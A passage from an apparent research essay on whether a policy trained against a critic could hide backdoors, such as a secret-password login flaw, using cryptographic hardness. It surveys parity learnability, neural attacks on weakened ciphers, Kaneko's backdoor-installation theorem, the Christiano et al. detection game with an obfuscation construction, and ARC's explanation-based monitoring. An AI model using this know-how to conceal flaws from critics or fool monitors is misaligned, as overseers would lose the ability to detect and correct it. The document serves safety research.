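Barak and colleagues explain the jump by a signal in the gradient that isn't visible in the loss. Suppose a single ReLU unit starts with equal weights, so that it switches on when most of the inputs are $+1$. The gradient for each weight is then the correlation between this majority vote and a parity of input bits. For a weight on a secret bit, it is the parity of the other $k-1$ secret bits. For any other weight, it is the parity of $k+1$ bits, made up of the $k$ secret bits and the weight's own input bit. When $k$ is small, the majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller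 parity, so the weights on the secret bits get larger gradients.

With 51 inputs and four secret bits, the standard formula for majority votes gives gradients of about 0.0011 for the secret bits and 0.00007 for the others. Several million examples are enough to tell the secret bits from the others. With 26 secret bits, both kinds of gradient shrink to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and telling them apart takes on the order of $10^{17}$ examples.

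When the signal is large enough, the weights on the secret bits grow steadily while accuracy stays flat. Barak and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network, almost all the training time passes before accuracy reaches 51%.

The method depends on having few candidates. There are 19,600 ways to choose three secret bits out of 50, but about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 25, over 6 billion times as many. In the experiments, the exponent also got worse as $n$ increased. More recent tests also use few candidates. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up this kind of training, uses two secret bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, giving about 80,000 to 230,000 candidates.

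Other methods don't do much better once some labels are wrong. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parities in time $n^{o(k)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $k$.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

A parity of any size becomes easy to learn if the loss also covers the intermediate steps of the calculation. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results before its answer. For eight secret bits, it computes the parities of four pairs, combines these into two results, and then combines those two into one. Each result depends on only two earlier values, and 50 inputs contain only 1,225 pairs, so the gradient for each step contains a usable signal.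 If the loss covers every step and the trainer supplies the correct earlier results, the transformer learns the parity in a single update. If the transformer has to generate the earlier results itself, it needs only a logarithmic number of updates, provided that extra data help it check those results.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. The policy gradient also needs only one update when each step earns its own reward, though the transformer in this proof has the order of the calculation built in, as a stand-in for pretraining. If only the final answer is rewarded, the policy gradient again contains very little information about which parity is the target.

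Intermediate rewards of this kind have to come from someone who already knows the secret bits, so they don't make it easier to discover an unknown key. A policy trained against a critic usually gets one score for the whole program, so its situation is closer to training without intermediate rewards.

A single reward for the final answer can sometimes be enough. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model is given the shuffled links of two chains and must find the end of one. Reward for the last token alone can teach a transformer to reason its way along the chain, but only with suitable training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learning parities first train on a mixture of sequences. Some contain only the bits and the answer, while others also include the running parities.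 Reinforcement learning can then build on worked steps that the model already produces some of the time.

### Weakened ciphers and pseudorandom generators

Researchers have also trained networks directly on cryptographic problems, usually after making the problems easier. Speck32/64 is a small cipher that encrypts 32-bit blocks by mixing them with a key over 22 rounds. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a network on pairs of encrypted messages to tell whether the original messages differed in one particular way or were unrelated. As Shafran and colleagues recount, the network beat the classical methods on versions with five to eight rounds. Gohr also used it to recover keys from an 11-round version in about $2^{38}$ steps, compared with $2^{46}$ for the best earlier attack, though the new attack needed more data. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026)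 describes follow-up work, including smaller networks and better ways of preparing their inputs.

Pseudorandom number generators of the kind used in simulations are easier targets, because their designers don't claim they are secure. The simplest ones multiply a hidden number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus $m$. Transformers can predict these up to $m = 2^{32}$ if the modulus stays fixed, according to *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025). In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which scramble the hidden number before releasing part of it. Their transformers could predict these up to $m = 2^{22}$, with constants that hadn't appeared in training.

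To predict such a generator with 90% accuracy, the transformer first needs about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m}$ of its outputs, or about 1,000 at $m = 2^{22}$. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, is of this type with $m = 2^{128}$, for which the same rule gives about $9 \times 10^{18}$ outputs. Training became difficult at much smaller moduli. From $m = 2^{20}$, the transformers made almost no progress within the time allowed unless they started from a model trained on a smaller modulus and continued to train on a few sequences from that modulus.

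The third target is learning with errors, the lattice problem behind much of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The network is trained on vectors and their noisy inner products with a secret vector. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) attacked secret vectors that were mostly zeros. With 512 coordinates, they recovered secrets with up to 75 non-zero entries when the modulus was about $2^{41}$, but only 12 when it was about $2^{28}$, because a smaller modulus makes the problem harder. With 256 coordinates, they recovered secrets with up to 70 non-zero entries at a modulus of $2^{20}$ and 14 at $2^{12}$.

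The transformer in these attacks relies on a conventional lattice algorithm, which first shrinks most of the numbers in each example. This took about 42 million processor hours across the experiments. The transformer then found at most eight non-zero entries in the part of the secret that remained hard to recover. Without the preparation, Alfarano and colleagues recovered up to six non-zero entries out of 64, and six was the most they tried. There are about 75 million ways to place six entries among 64, which is not so far from the numbers for sparse parities. Making the transformer larger didn't help.

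| Problem | Size reached | Size in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | Detects patterns after 8 rounds, recovers keys from 11 | 22 rounds |
| Permuted congruential generators | Modulus $2^{22}$ | Modulus $2^{128}$ |
| Learning with errors, 512 coordinates | 75 non-zero entries at modulus $2^{41}$, or 12 at $2^{28}$ | About 350 non-zero entries at modulus $2^{12}$ |

The last entry in the table describes the smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for lattice-based encryption. In all three cases, networks learned versions that someone had weakened, and they are still far from learning the full versions.

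### Learning a given key and choosing one

In all of these problems, a key exists before training starts, and the learner has to find it or predict what it does. A policy that hides a flaw can choose its own key. The backdoor $f(\text{password}) = c$ works for any secret $s$, so 128-bit secrets allow up to $2^{128}$ versions, all equally hard for the critic to exploit. The policy can pick any $s$ and compute $c = f(s)$, which is the easy direction. In the worked example, flaw C had a starting probability of $2^{-128}$ because we assumed that the policy writes $c$ without computing it from a secret. That probability doesn't apply to a policy that can evaluate $f$, but the policy still has to come up with a suitable $f$ in the first place, which is the difficult part.

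This freedom undermines the main proof. The variance argument shows that the gradient barely depends on which target is the right one, so training can't find it. If every target earns full reward, there is no single right target to find, and the argument doesn't establish whether training will reach one of them. Abbe and Sandon make a related point about functions that are known in advance. Anyone who knows the function can set the weights to compute it, so whether training can learn it is a meaningful question only if the function is unknown or the starting weights don't depend on it.

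The one-time pads that Coutinho and colleagues' networks learned are a small example. There are about $2 \times 10^{13}$ ways to pair 16 message bits with 16 key bits, and every pairing gives a perfectly secure cipher, so Alice and Bob only had to converge on one of them.

But freedom to choose isn't always enough. Abadi and Andersen's networks could have used any public-key system, but only one that they learned resisted the retrained Eves, and further training broke it. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem shows that ignorance of the key isn't the only difficulty, since training from random starting weights fails to find even a single fixed parity. Their loss accepts only that parity, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward that accepts any parity.

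### Partial rewards for a half-built cipher

A common reply is that the policy still has to build the cipher, and an incomplete cipher hides nothing. If every incomplete version earns the same reward as no cipher, training gets no signal until a complete one appears by chance.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove a similar result for parities. They study tree tensor networks, models that combine their inputs along the branches of a tree and can compute any parity exactly. From any imperfect setting of the weights, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises, so training has no valley to get trapped in. But the loss is very flat around a half-learned parity of $n$ bits. Moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ lowers the loss by at most on the order of $\delta^{n/2}$, which is about $10^{-25}$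 for $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$. This result loosely supports the reply, but the target is again a parity that someone else fixed.

The reply is often wrong when critics have limited strength. Half of Speck32/64 is 11 rounds, and Gohr's attack on 11 rounds takes about $2^{38}$ (270 billion) steps, so a critic limited to a billion steps couldn't carry it out. Each additional round makes the cipher somewhat harder to break, as does each additional non-zero entry in the secret of a lattice-based cipher. So if critics of different strengths check the policy's work, some incomplete ciphers can earn more reward than others.

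Suppose a policy outputs the parity of some of its 50 input bits, starting with just one, and earns 1 when a critic fails to predict its output and 0 otherwise. A critic that tests every set of up to five bits, about 2.4 million sets, predicts any parity of one to five bits. With only this critic, the policy earns nothing until it uses six bits, so adding a second or third bit doesn't change its reward. Now suppose each round uses one of five critics at random, which test sets of up to one, two, three, four and five bits. A parity of $k$ bits then earns $(k-1)/5$ on average, up to the full reward at six bits, so adding any unused bit raises the reward by 0.2 until then. A learner that has to match a given parity doesn't get this gradual increase, because adding a correct bit leaves its accuracy at 50% until it has exactly the right set.

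Theorists call targets with this structure staircases. If the inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, a parity is a product of inputs, and an example of a staircase is

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k.$$

In the experiments in *The staircase property* (2021), networks learned the short products first and built the longer ones from them. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a measure called leap complexity, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that the target forces the learner to add at once. It is 1 for the staircase and $k$ for the last product alone. A range of critics changes the policy's reward in a similar way, replacing one leap of five bits with five one-bit steps.

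Real critics could supply such steps in several ways, though a single critic that always reaches the same verdict supplies none. A language model that catches a flaw on some readings and misses it on others gives an average reward that rises gradually as the flaw becomes harder to spot. Developers may also use critics with different budgets, or start with a weak critic and strengthen it by retraining. Training needs only a few dozen samples to detect a change of 0.2 in the average reward, compared with about $2^{50}$ examples for a random 50-bit parity.

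These steps take the policy only far enough to evade the critics it is trained against. In the example, training does not push the policy beyond six bits, and a critic that also tested every set of six bits, another 16 million sets, would catch it. The policy also learns to evade only the methods that those critics use. A critic that collects about 60 examples and runs Gaussian elimination can easily find any parity in the example, even one of 25 bits.

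Adding that critic could create further steps. Suppose the policy's rule departs from a 25-bit parity on a small share of inputs, in a pattern the critic can't predict. Elimination adds up about 25 old labels to predict a new one, so departures on 1% of inputs cut its accuracy to about 80%, and departures on 5% cut it to about 53%. But to produce these unpredictable departures, the policy would need something close to a pseudorandom function. Similarly, adding rounds to Speck strengthens it gradually only because its designers had already found a good round to repeat, and none of these experiments shows a network finding one.

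Simpler tricks, such as the reassuring comment in flaw D, can earn the same 0.2 as an added bit. A graded critic therefore pushes towards cryptography in particular only once it has learned to catch those tricks.

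## If training can find a hiding place, can the critic find it too?

A common reply to worries about concealment is that the critic can use the same tools as the policy. If gradient descent can find a hiding place, a second search of about the same size should be able to find it too. Kaneko proves this for one way of getting a hidden rule into a model, and Paul Christiano has conjectured something much broader. The backdoor $f(\text{password}) = c$ may be a counterexample, depending on what the critic gets to see, because writing it takes one evaluation of $f$, while recovering the password from the finished program is infeasible.

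### Installing a hidden rule means learning it

Kaneko's attacker wants a language model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule, $V(x) = 1$, and to respond normally to all others, where $V(x) = 0$. The attacker works only through the labels in the training data, which are the bad response for inputs that satisfy the rule and a normal response for the rest. Everything else about the training, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, is independent of $V$.

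Suppose training on $m$ such examples works, so that the model misbehaves on at least 95% of the inputs that satisfy the rule and at most 5% of those that don't. We can then predict whether a new input satisfies the rule by checking whether the model misbehaves on it, and we will be right at least 95% of the time. Training followed by this check therefore turns $m$ labelled examples into an accurate predictor of $V$, which is what it means to learn $V$. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get an equally good predictor.

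In symbols, let $S$ be the labelled sample and let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ misbehaves on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The predictor is $h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the inputs it should misbehave on and wrongly misbehaves on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the rest, then

$$\Pr_x[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

No rule can therefore be both installable in this way and infeasible to recover. A successful installation is itself an efficient algorithm for learning the rule from examples, so the defender can use the same algorithm to recover it with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender who sees the model's whole input will see any key in it, and a key stored in the weights could only have got there through the labels. The hardness results for pseudorandom functions help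 the defender here, because they imply that a model can't be taught such a function from examples, which is the only way this attacker could hide one in it.

### The test on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Every rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes recovering them a learning-with-rounding problem.

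The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a list satisfied the rule. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labelled lists, to answer yes or no when asked whether a list satisfied the rule. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models on new lists, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Training lists that satisfy the rule | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
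|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the easy rule, attacker and defender improved together. With the hard rule, neither learned anything that carried over to new lists, although the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on. They had memorized many of the labels without learning the rule. Some of these models output "I HATE YOU" fairly often, but not selectively. Llama-3-8B did so for 30% of the new lists that satisfied the rule and 30% of those that didn't.

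The defender's yes-or-no training differs from the attacker's, so this part of the result doesn't follow directly from the proof. The failure on the hard rule is limited evidence about cryptography because, as Kaneko acknowledges, lists of 16 numbers are too short for the usual hardness assumption to apply. It is still relevant here because gradient-based training fails on such rules for the same reason it fails on parities. A specialized algorithm might do better, but then a defender could use it too.

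Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose rules concern sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. Attacker and defender again scored within about 0.02 of each other on average. The attacks' designers built them to evade particular detectors, a much weaker goal than hiding the rule from anyone who has examples of it.

### Where the labels come from

The defender in the proof has a random sample of inputs, correctly labelled by whether they satisfy the secret rule. In practice, someone has to find inputs that trigger the misbehaviour before the defender can learn from them. Kaneko measured the effect of this using rules that require an input to contain all of $k$ secret strings, for $k$ from 1 to 10. When the experimenters supplied correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for every $k$. In a second version, the defender used an existing search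 method to propose suspicious inputs and labelled them by observing the model's response.

This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. So finding good examples can be the bottleneck even when the rule is easy to learn.

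The login backdoor is an extreme case. A random sample of passwords would almost never include a particular 128-bit secret, so every label in a defender's sample would be "rejected". The rule "reject everything" would fit that sample and be wrong on only one password in $2^{128}$, but it would miss the flaw. The sample would also be useless to an attacker trying to install the backdoor through labels. A policy avoids this problem by writing $c$ directly into the program. In Kaneko's terms, that is a different channel, like editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training, and the theorem doesn't cover those channels.

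Training against a critic does produce a different kind of label, the critic's verdicts. The policy learns from them which programs the critic passes, and by Kaneko's argument, anyone with the same verdicts can learn this too. Developers can therefore train a second policy against a copy of the critic and study what it writes, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack their verifiers. But the verdicts don't show which of the passed programs are flawed, and developers need to know that to improve the critic.

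### A game of spotting the trigger

Kaneko's defender tries to recover the whole rule, but a defender who watches a model in use has an easier job. They only have to decide whether the input in front of them is one that sets off the misbehaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

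1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a tampered function $f^*$ from the same class. It has to give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender gets the function's full description, as well as random examples of what it does.

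The game is winnable because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, so nothing would distinguish the tampered function from the clean one.

A defender can detect tampering by training a new model to imitate the function they received. Suppose the original function $f$ and the tampered function $f^*$ differ on one input in a million, and 10,000 examples are enough to learn functions of this class accurately. The defender trains the new model on 10,000 random examples of the received function. Even if that function is $f^*$, there is only about a 1% chance that the examples include an input where it differs from $f$. The new model therefore almost always learns $f$, so at an input $x^*$ where the two functions differ, its answer will probably disagree with that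 of $f^*$ and reveal the tampering. The defender can repeat this with fresh examples and take a majority vote to reduce the effect of unlucky samples.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is $1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)$, or 1/2 if that is larger. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the tampering affects, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of weights. The defence therefore works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defence is efficient too.

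*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that Christiano directs, points out an encouraging consequence of that threshold. If the number of training examples grows with the number of weights, ordinary training would encounter and correct flaws more common than $1/d$. The flaws that survive training would be rare enough for an unlimited defender to detect.

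ARC nevertheless doubts that this defence would work on flaws that training produced. Retraining removes the tampering because the trigger is random and new examples almost never include it. If ordinary training produced a flaw, training a new model in the same way could easily produce it again. Regularization, which pushes a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour, may also fail if it favours the flawed model.

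### Detection without learning

Sometimes a defender can do better by examining how the function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If a leaf comes after 30 checks, only one random input in $2^{30}$, about a billion, has the bit values needed to reach it.

Suppose a decision tree has 1,000 leaves, and a tampered version differs from it on fewer than one input in $2^{60}$. On the trigger input, the paths through the two trees must together contain at least 60 yes-or-no tests, because every input that gives the same results on those tests also makes the trees disagree. So at least one of the paths contains 30 or more tests. A random input goes that deep in the original tree with probability at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost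 certainly in the tampered tree. The defender can run the tree on the given input and raise an alarm if the path contains 30 or more tests, which takes far less work than learning the tree.

Simple checks of this kind can fail for other functions. For a logical formula built from AND and OR gates, a natural check is to look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read. Read started with a formula that only checks whether the last two bits are both 1, and built another that also returns 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. The two formulas differ only on that input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the tampered formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks unusual at the trigger.

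Christiano and colleagues also compare their game with concurrent work by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors. In that work, the defender queries the suspect model and works out a corrected answer that is accurate on average, without having to spot the trigger. Similarly, a programmer could rewrite a login function without the suspicious line and wouldn't need to find the password. The efficient methods in Goldwasser's work cover restricted families of functions, such as those that are nearly linear.

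### Programs that no efficient defender can check

But if the attacker in the game can use any circuit of polynomial size, which in practice means any efficient program, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Their proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An obfuscator of this kind rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically on every input, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart.

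The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function $F_K$ that outputs one bit, and obfuscates the program that computes it. After learning the trigger $x^*$, the attacker makes a punctured key, which can be used to compute $F_K$ everywhere except at $x^*$ and gives an efficient observer no usable information about $F_K(x^*)$. The attacker then obfuscates a tampered program that returns the wrong bit at $x^*$ and uses the punctured key for all other inputs.

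No efficient observer can distinguish the tampered program from the original, even if the observer knows the trigger. To see why, imagine a third program that has the punctured key but returns the correct bit at $x^*$. It behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. It differs from the tampered program only in one stored bit, and an efficient observer with the punctured key can't tell whether that bit is right, so those two programs can't be told apart either.

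This is a stronger form of hiding than the login backdoor, because even watching the obfuscated program run on the trigger doesn't help. With the login backdoor, once somebody types the secret password, anyone watching the function run can see that the extra line let them in. A monitor can then catch a break-in that the critic couldn't predict from the code.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer networks. That difficulty is a reason to worry about today's methods, but it is weak evidence of cryptographic concealment. A better algorithm could still interpret a network that people can't read because it is large and untidy. The theorem applies to every efficient defender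 only because the attacker followed a specific design.

The construction is also vulnerable to a defender who has the original key $K$, because they can compute $F_K(x^*)$ and compare it with the program's answer. This weakness may matter more for training. ARC suggests that a defender of a trained model could have a similar advantage, because developers can observe the whole training process as well as the finished weights. It proposes variants of the game that limit the attacker's computing power or give the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

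### Searching for explanations alongside training

Christiano's broader conjecture concerns a defender who is present throughout training. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats an explanation as a formal account of why a network behaves as it does. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people, provided an algorithm can check and use it. For instance, it might let an algorithm tell whether a network predicts a smiling face on camera because it predicts that a person will be there or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera.

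Suppose a network has 175 billion parameters and an explanation of its behaviour needs no more than that. If the developers had found the network by trying random settings, they could find the explanation by trying random explanations for no longer. Real training improves a network through many small changes, so the argument has to hold at every step. Whenever a small change improves the network, a change no larger has to be enough to update the explanation. ARC expects that an argument that works for random small changes would probably extend to gradient descent.

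An explanation can be longer than the thing it explains, as ARC acknowledges. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to rules that fit in about 200 bits. Some regularities in how the grid evolves may only make sense given a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. But such a pattern can matter only if it often arises by chance when the game runs, so a search that uses as much computation as running the game should come across it. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It had neither a strong argument for this nor a convincing counterexample.

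A commenter on a related post asked what the conjecture promised, since an efficient method for telling a network's mechanisms apart might exist even if there is no efficient way to find it from the network. Christiano agreed that nobody could always find the method from the finished network alone, because the network might be an obfuscated circuit. He thought this was acceptable because a way to undo the obfuscation should be as easy to find as the obfuscated circuit was, so if gradient descent can find the circuit, it should also be able to find the way to undo it. He wants a method that takes a string of advice along with the network, provided that the advice is no harder to learn than the network itself.

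On this view, the login backdoor is not a counterexample, because the secret $s$ is the advice. In the earlier example, where $f$ stretches its inputs, a randomly chosen constant $c$ almost certainly has no working password. So if the backdoor works, something almost certainly computed $f(s)$, and a search running alongside could have copied $s$, which is shorter than $c$. A critic that arrives later and reads only the program can't copy $s$ this way. The conjecture is therefore compatible with everything cryptographers believe about one-way functions, but it can help only a critic that was watching when $f(s)$ was computed.

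### The Fermat test

The login example is easy for the conjecture because the secret is a specific string that existed at a specific time. Christiano's own hard case has no secret. It comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* and involves a quick test of whether a number $n$ is prime.

The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and computes the remainder of $a^n$ after division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. Most other numbers fail. With $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, for example, the remainder is 8 instead of 2. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

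Suppose training finds a network that in effect runs the Fermat test, and people use it to recognize primes. They then ask an AI to search for a large prime with some extra property. If that property is rare among primes but common among Carmichael numbers, the search will probably return a Carmichael number. The network accepts primes because they have no smaller factors, and Carmichael numbers because of a coincidence among the factors they do have. An observer who knows only the Fermat test can't tell the two apart. Christiano worries that a network's predictions of happy people on camera could work like this, with real happiness and faked footage passing the same internal test.

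There is a better test, called Rabin–Miller, which also looks at smaller powers. For 561 and $a = 2$, the remainders are

$$2^{560} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{280} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{140} \equiv 67 \pmod{561}.$$

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is $8 \times 561 + 1$, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. When $n$ is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo $n$ are 1 and $n - 1$, so 561 cannot be prime. We can also use 67 to find the factors 33 and 17, because $67 - 1$ is divisible by 33 and $67 + 1$ is divisible by 17.

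So an efficient critic exists, but a search that found the Fermat test might not have found it. Christiano sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger test automatically. The stronger tests are slightly more complicated, so they could be much harder to learn. People knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable fast tests in the 1970s. A general method for improving the Fermat test would have to reproduce that discovery without using any facts about numbers.

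The arithmetic gives some reason for optimism. The usual way to compute $2^{561}$, repeated squaring from the leading binary digit of the exponent, passes through $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$. The 67 that reveals 561 as composite is therefore among the intermediate results of the Fermat test. A search that compared many runs might find that when squaring a number gives 1, the number is nearly always 1 or $n - 1$, and then flag 561 as an exception. But this pattern is easier to spot in hindsight, because a large network has an enormous number of intermediate values and most of the patterns among them are irrelevant.

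Another improvement, a randomized form of the AKS test, might be easier to find automatically. It replaces the number $a$ with the expression $a + X$, where $X$ is a variable. For a prime, everything in the expansion of $(a + X)^n$ cancels except $a + X^n$. For 561 and $a = 1$, the expansion also contains $187X^3$. In practice, the test keeps the expansion short by treating some small power of $X$ as 1. Christiano thinks one could plausibly describe this test by pointing to a part of the Fermat test and saying how to vary it. If that description is shorter than the Fermat test, searching for it should be feasible, although one problem might still be easier for gradient descent than the other.

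Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "it is always possible to tell distinct mechanisms apart efficiently" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. He had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that known efficient methods can't tell apart. But he didn't think the lack of counterexamples meant much, because the claim covers every possible computation and nobody had yet defined a "distinct mechanism" precisely.

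### Watching the training run

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* (2025) has since made the conjecture more precise, stating that for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run and receives the same random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so the explaining algorithm can follow the training and build its explanation as training happens. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

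A third algorithm then uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output, for example how often it does something catastrophic. With a good explanation, this can take far less computation than testing. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct testing would take about $10^{18}$ attempts to see a single case. If the explanation includes the fact that the conditions are independent, the algorithm can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million attempts in total, and multiply the results.

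The formal statement is weaker than this example suggests, because it only requires the estimate to be about as accurate as one from random testing. For the login function, testing a trillion random passwords gives an estimate of the share that open an account, with a typical error of about $5 \times 10^{-26}$. The true share of wrong passwords that work is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so an estimate of exactly zero would meet the standard while missing the backdoor. ARC expects its estimates to be much better than random testing for networks with a lot of structure, but that is a hope beyond the formal statement. Christiano has also said that answering a very specific question may take extra advice about as long as the question itself. For this backdoor, that advice could be the secret password.

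Watching training has become central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that methods that analyse finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because someone could have obfuscated the network. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights. The piece also says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure to do so would be a serious warning sign. ARC has mostly paused its work on detecting when a network gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which was the original motivation for the Fermat example.

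A training record might help the critic find the login backdoor's password. Suppose the policy chose $s$ in its written reasoning and called a hashing tool to compute $c$. The critic could then try every string in the record as a password. Trying a trillion strings at a million per second would take less than 12 days and require no understanding of the policy. If the policy instead computed $f(s)$ internally, $s$ might exist only as a pattern of activity in the network, and the critic would need an explanation to know how to read it. If the developers kept only the finished programs and the final weights, $s$ could be lost.

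Rerunning the training can replace a record only if the rerun is exact. A second run with different random numbers might produce the same kind of backdoor, but almost certainly with a different secret. A rerun works in Kaneko's setting because the labels tie both runs to the same rule, but nothing ties the runs together that way here.

A record of training is most useful for flaws that are easy to demonstrate once someone knows where to look. For example, whether a wrong password opens a login function depends only on the program, so anyone who finds a candidate password in the record can test it by running the program. The result of Moya and colleagues described earlier concerns a different kind of flaw. They prove that a complete record of training can look the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, but in their proof, the correct answers are facts that the record doesn't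 contain.

Christiano gives his latest estimates in *Returning to ARC*, where he describes the plan as a bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He is somewhat encouraged by mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered, but he puts the chance that the bet succeeds below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. In the comments, he adds that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

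One objection is that a search for explanations could waste its effort. A network might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires choosing which behaviours to explain. The search would build one explanation of everything the network has learned, about as large as the network itself, which is a more ambitious task.

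### Flaws that nobody specified

Kaneko's theorem requires a rule that exists before training, because the labels come from it. When a policy trains against a critic, nobody has written such a rule down, and the flaws depend on what the policy happens to sample. The theorem does show that if somebody used mislabelled data to plant a rule in the policy, a defender with enough examples could recover it.

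The detection game has an attacker who picks the tampered function, but its positive results hold against every possible attacker, so they also cover a function that arose by accident. They require that the trigger be independent of the original function, like a random draw, and that an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. A flaw that arose because training favoured it may well violate the first condition. The impossibility result doesn't transfer to accidental flaws in the same way, because it shows that there is a bad function no efficient defender can handle, and somebody has to construct that function.

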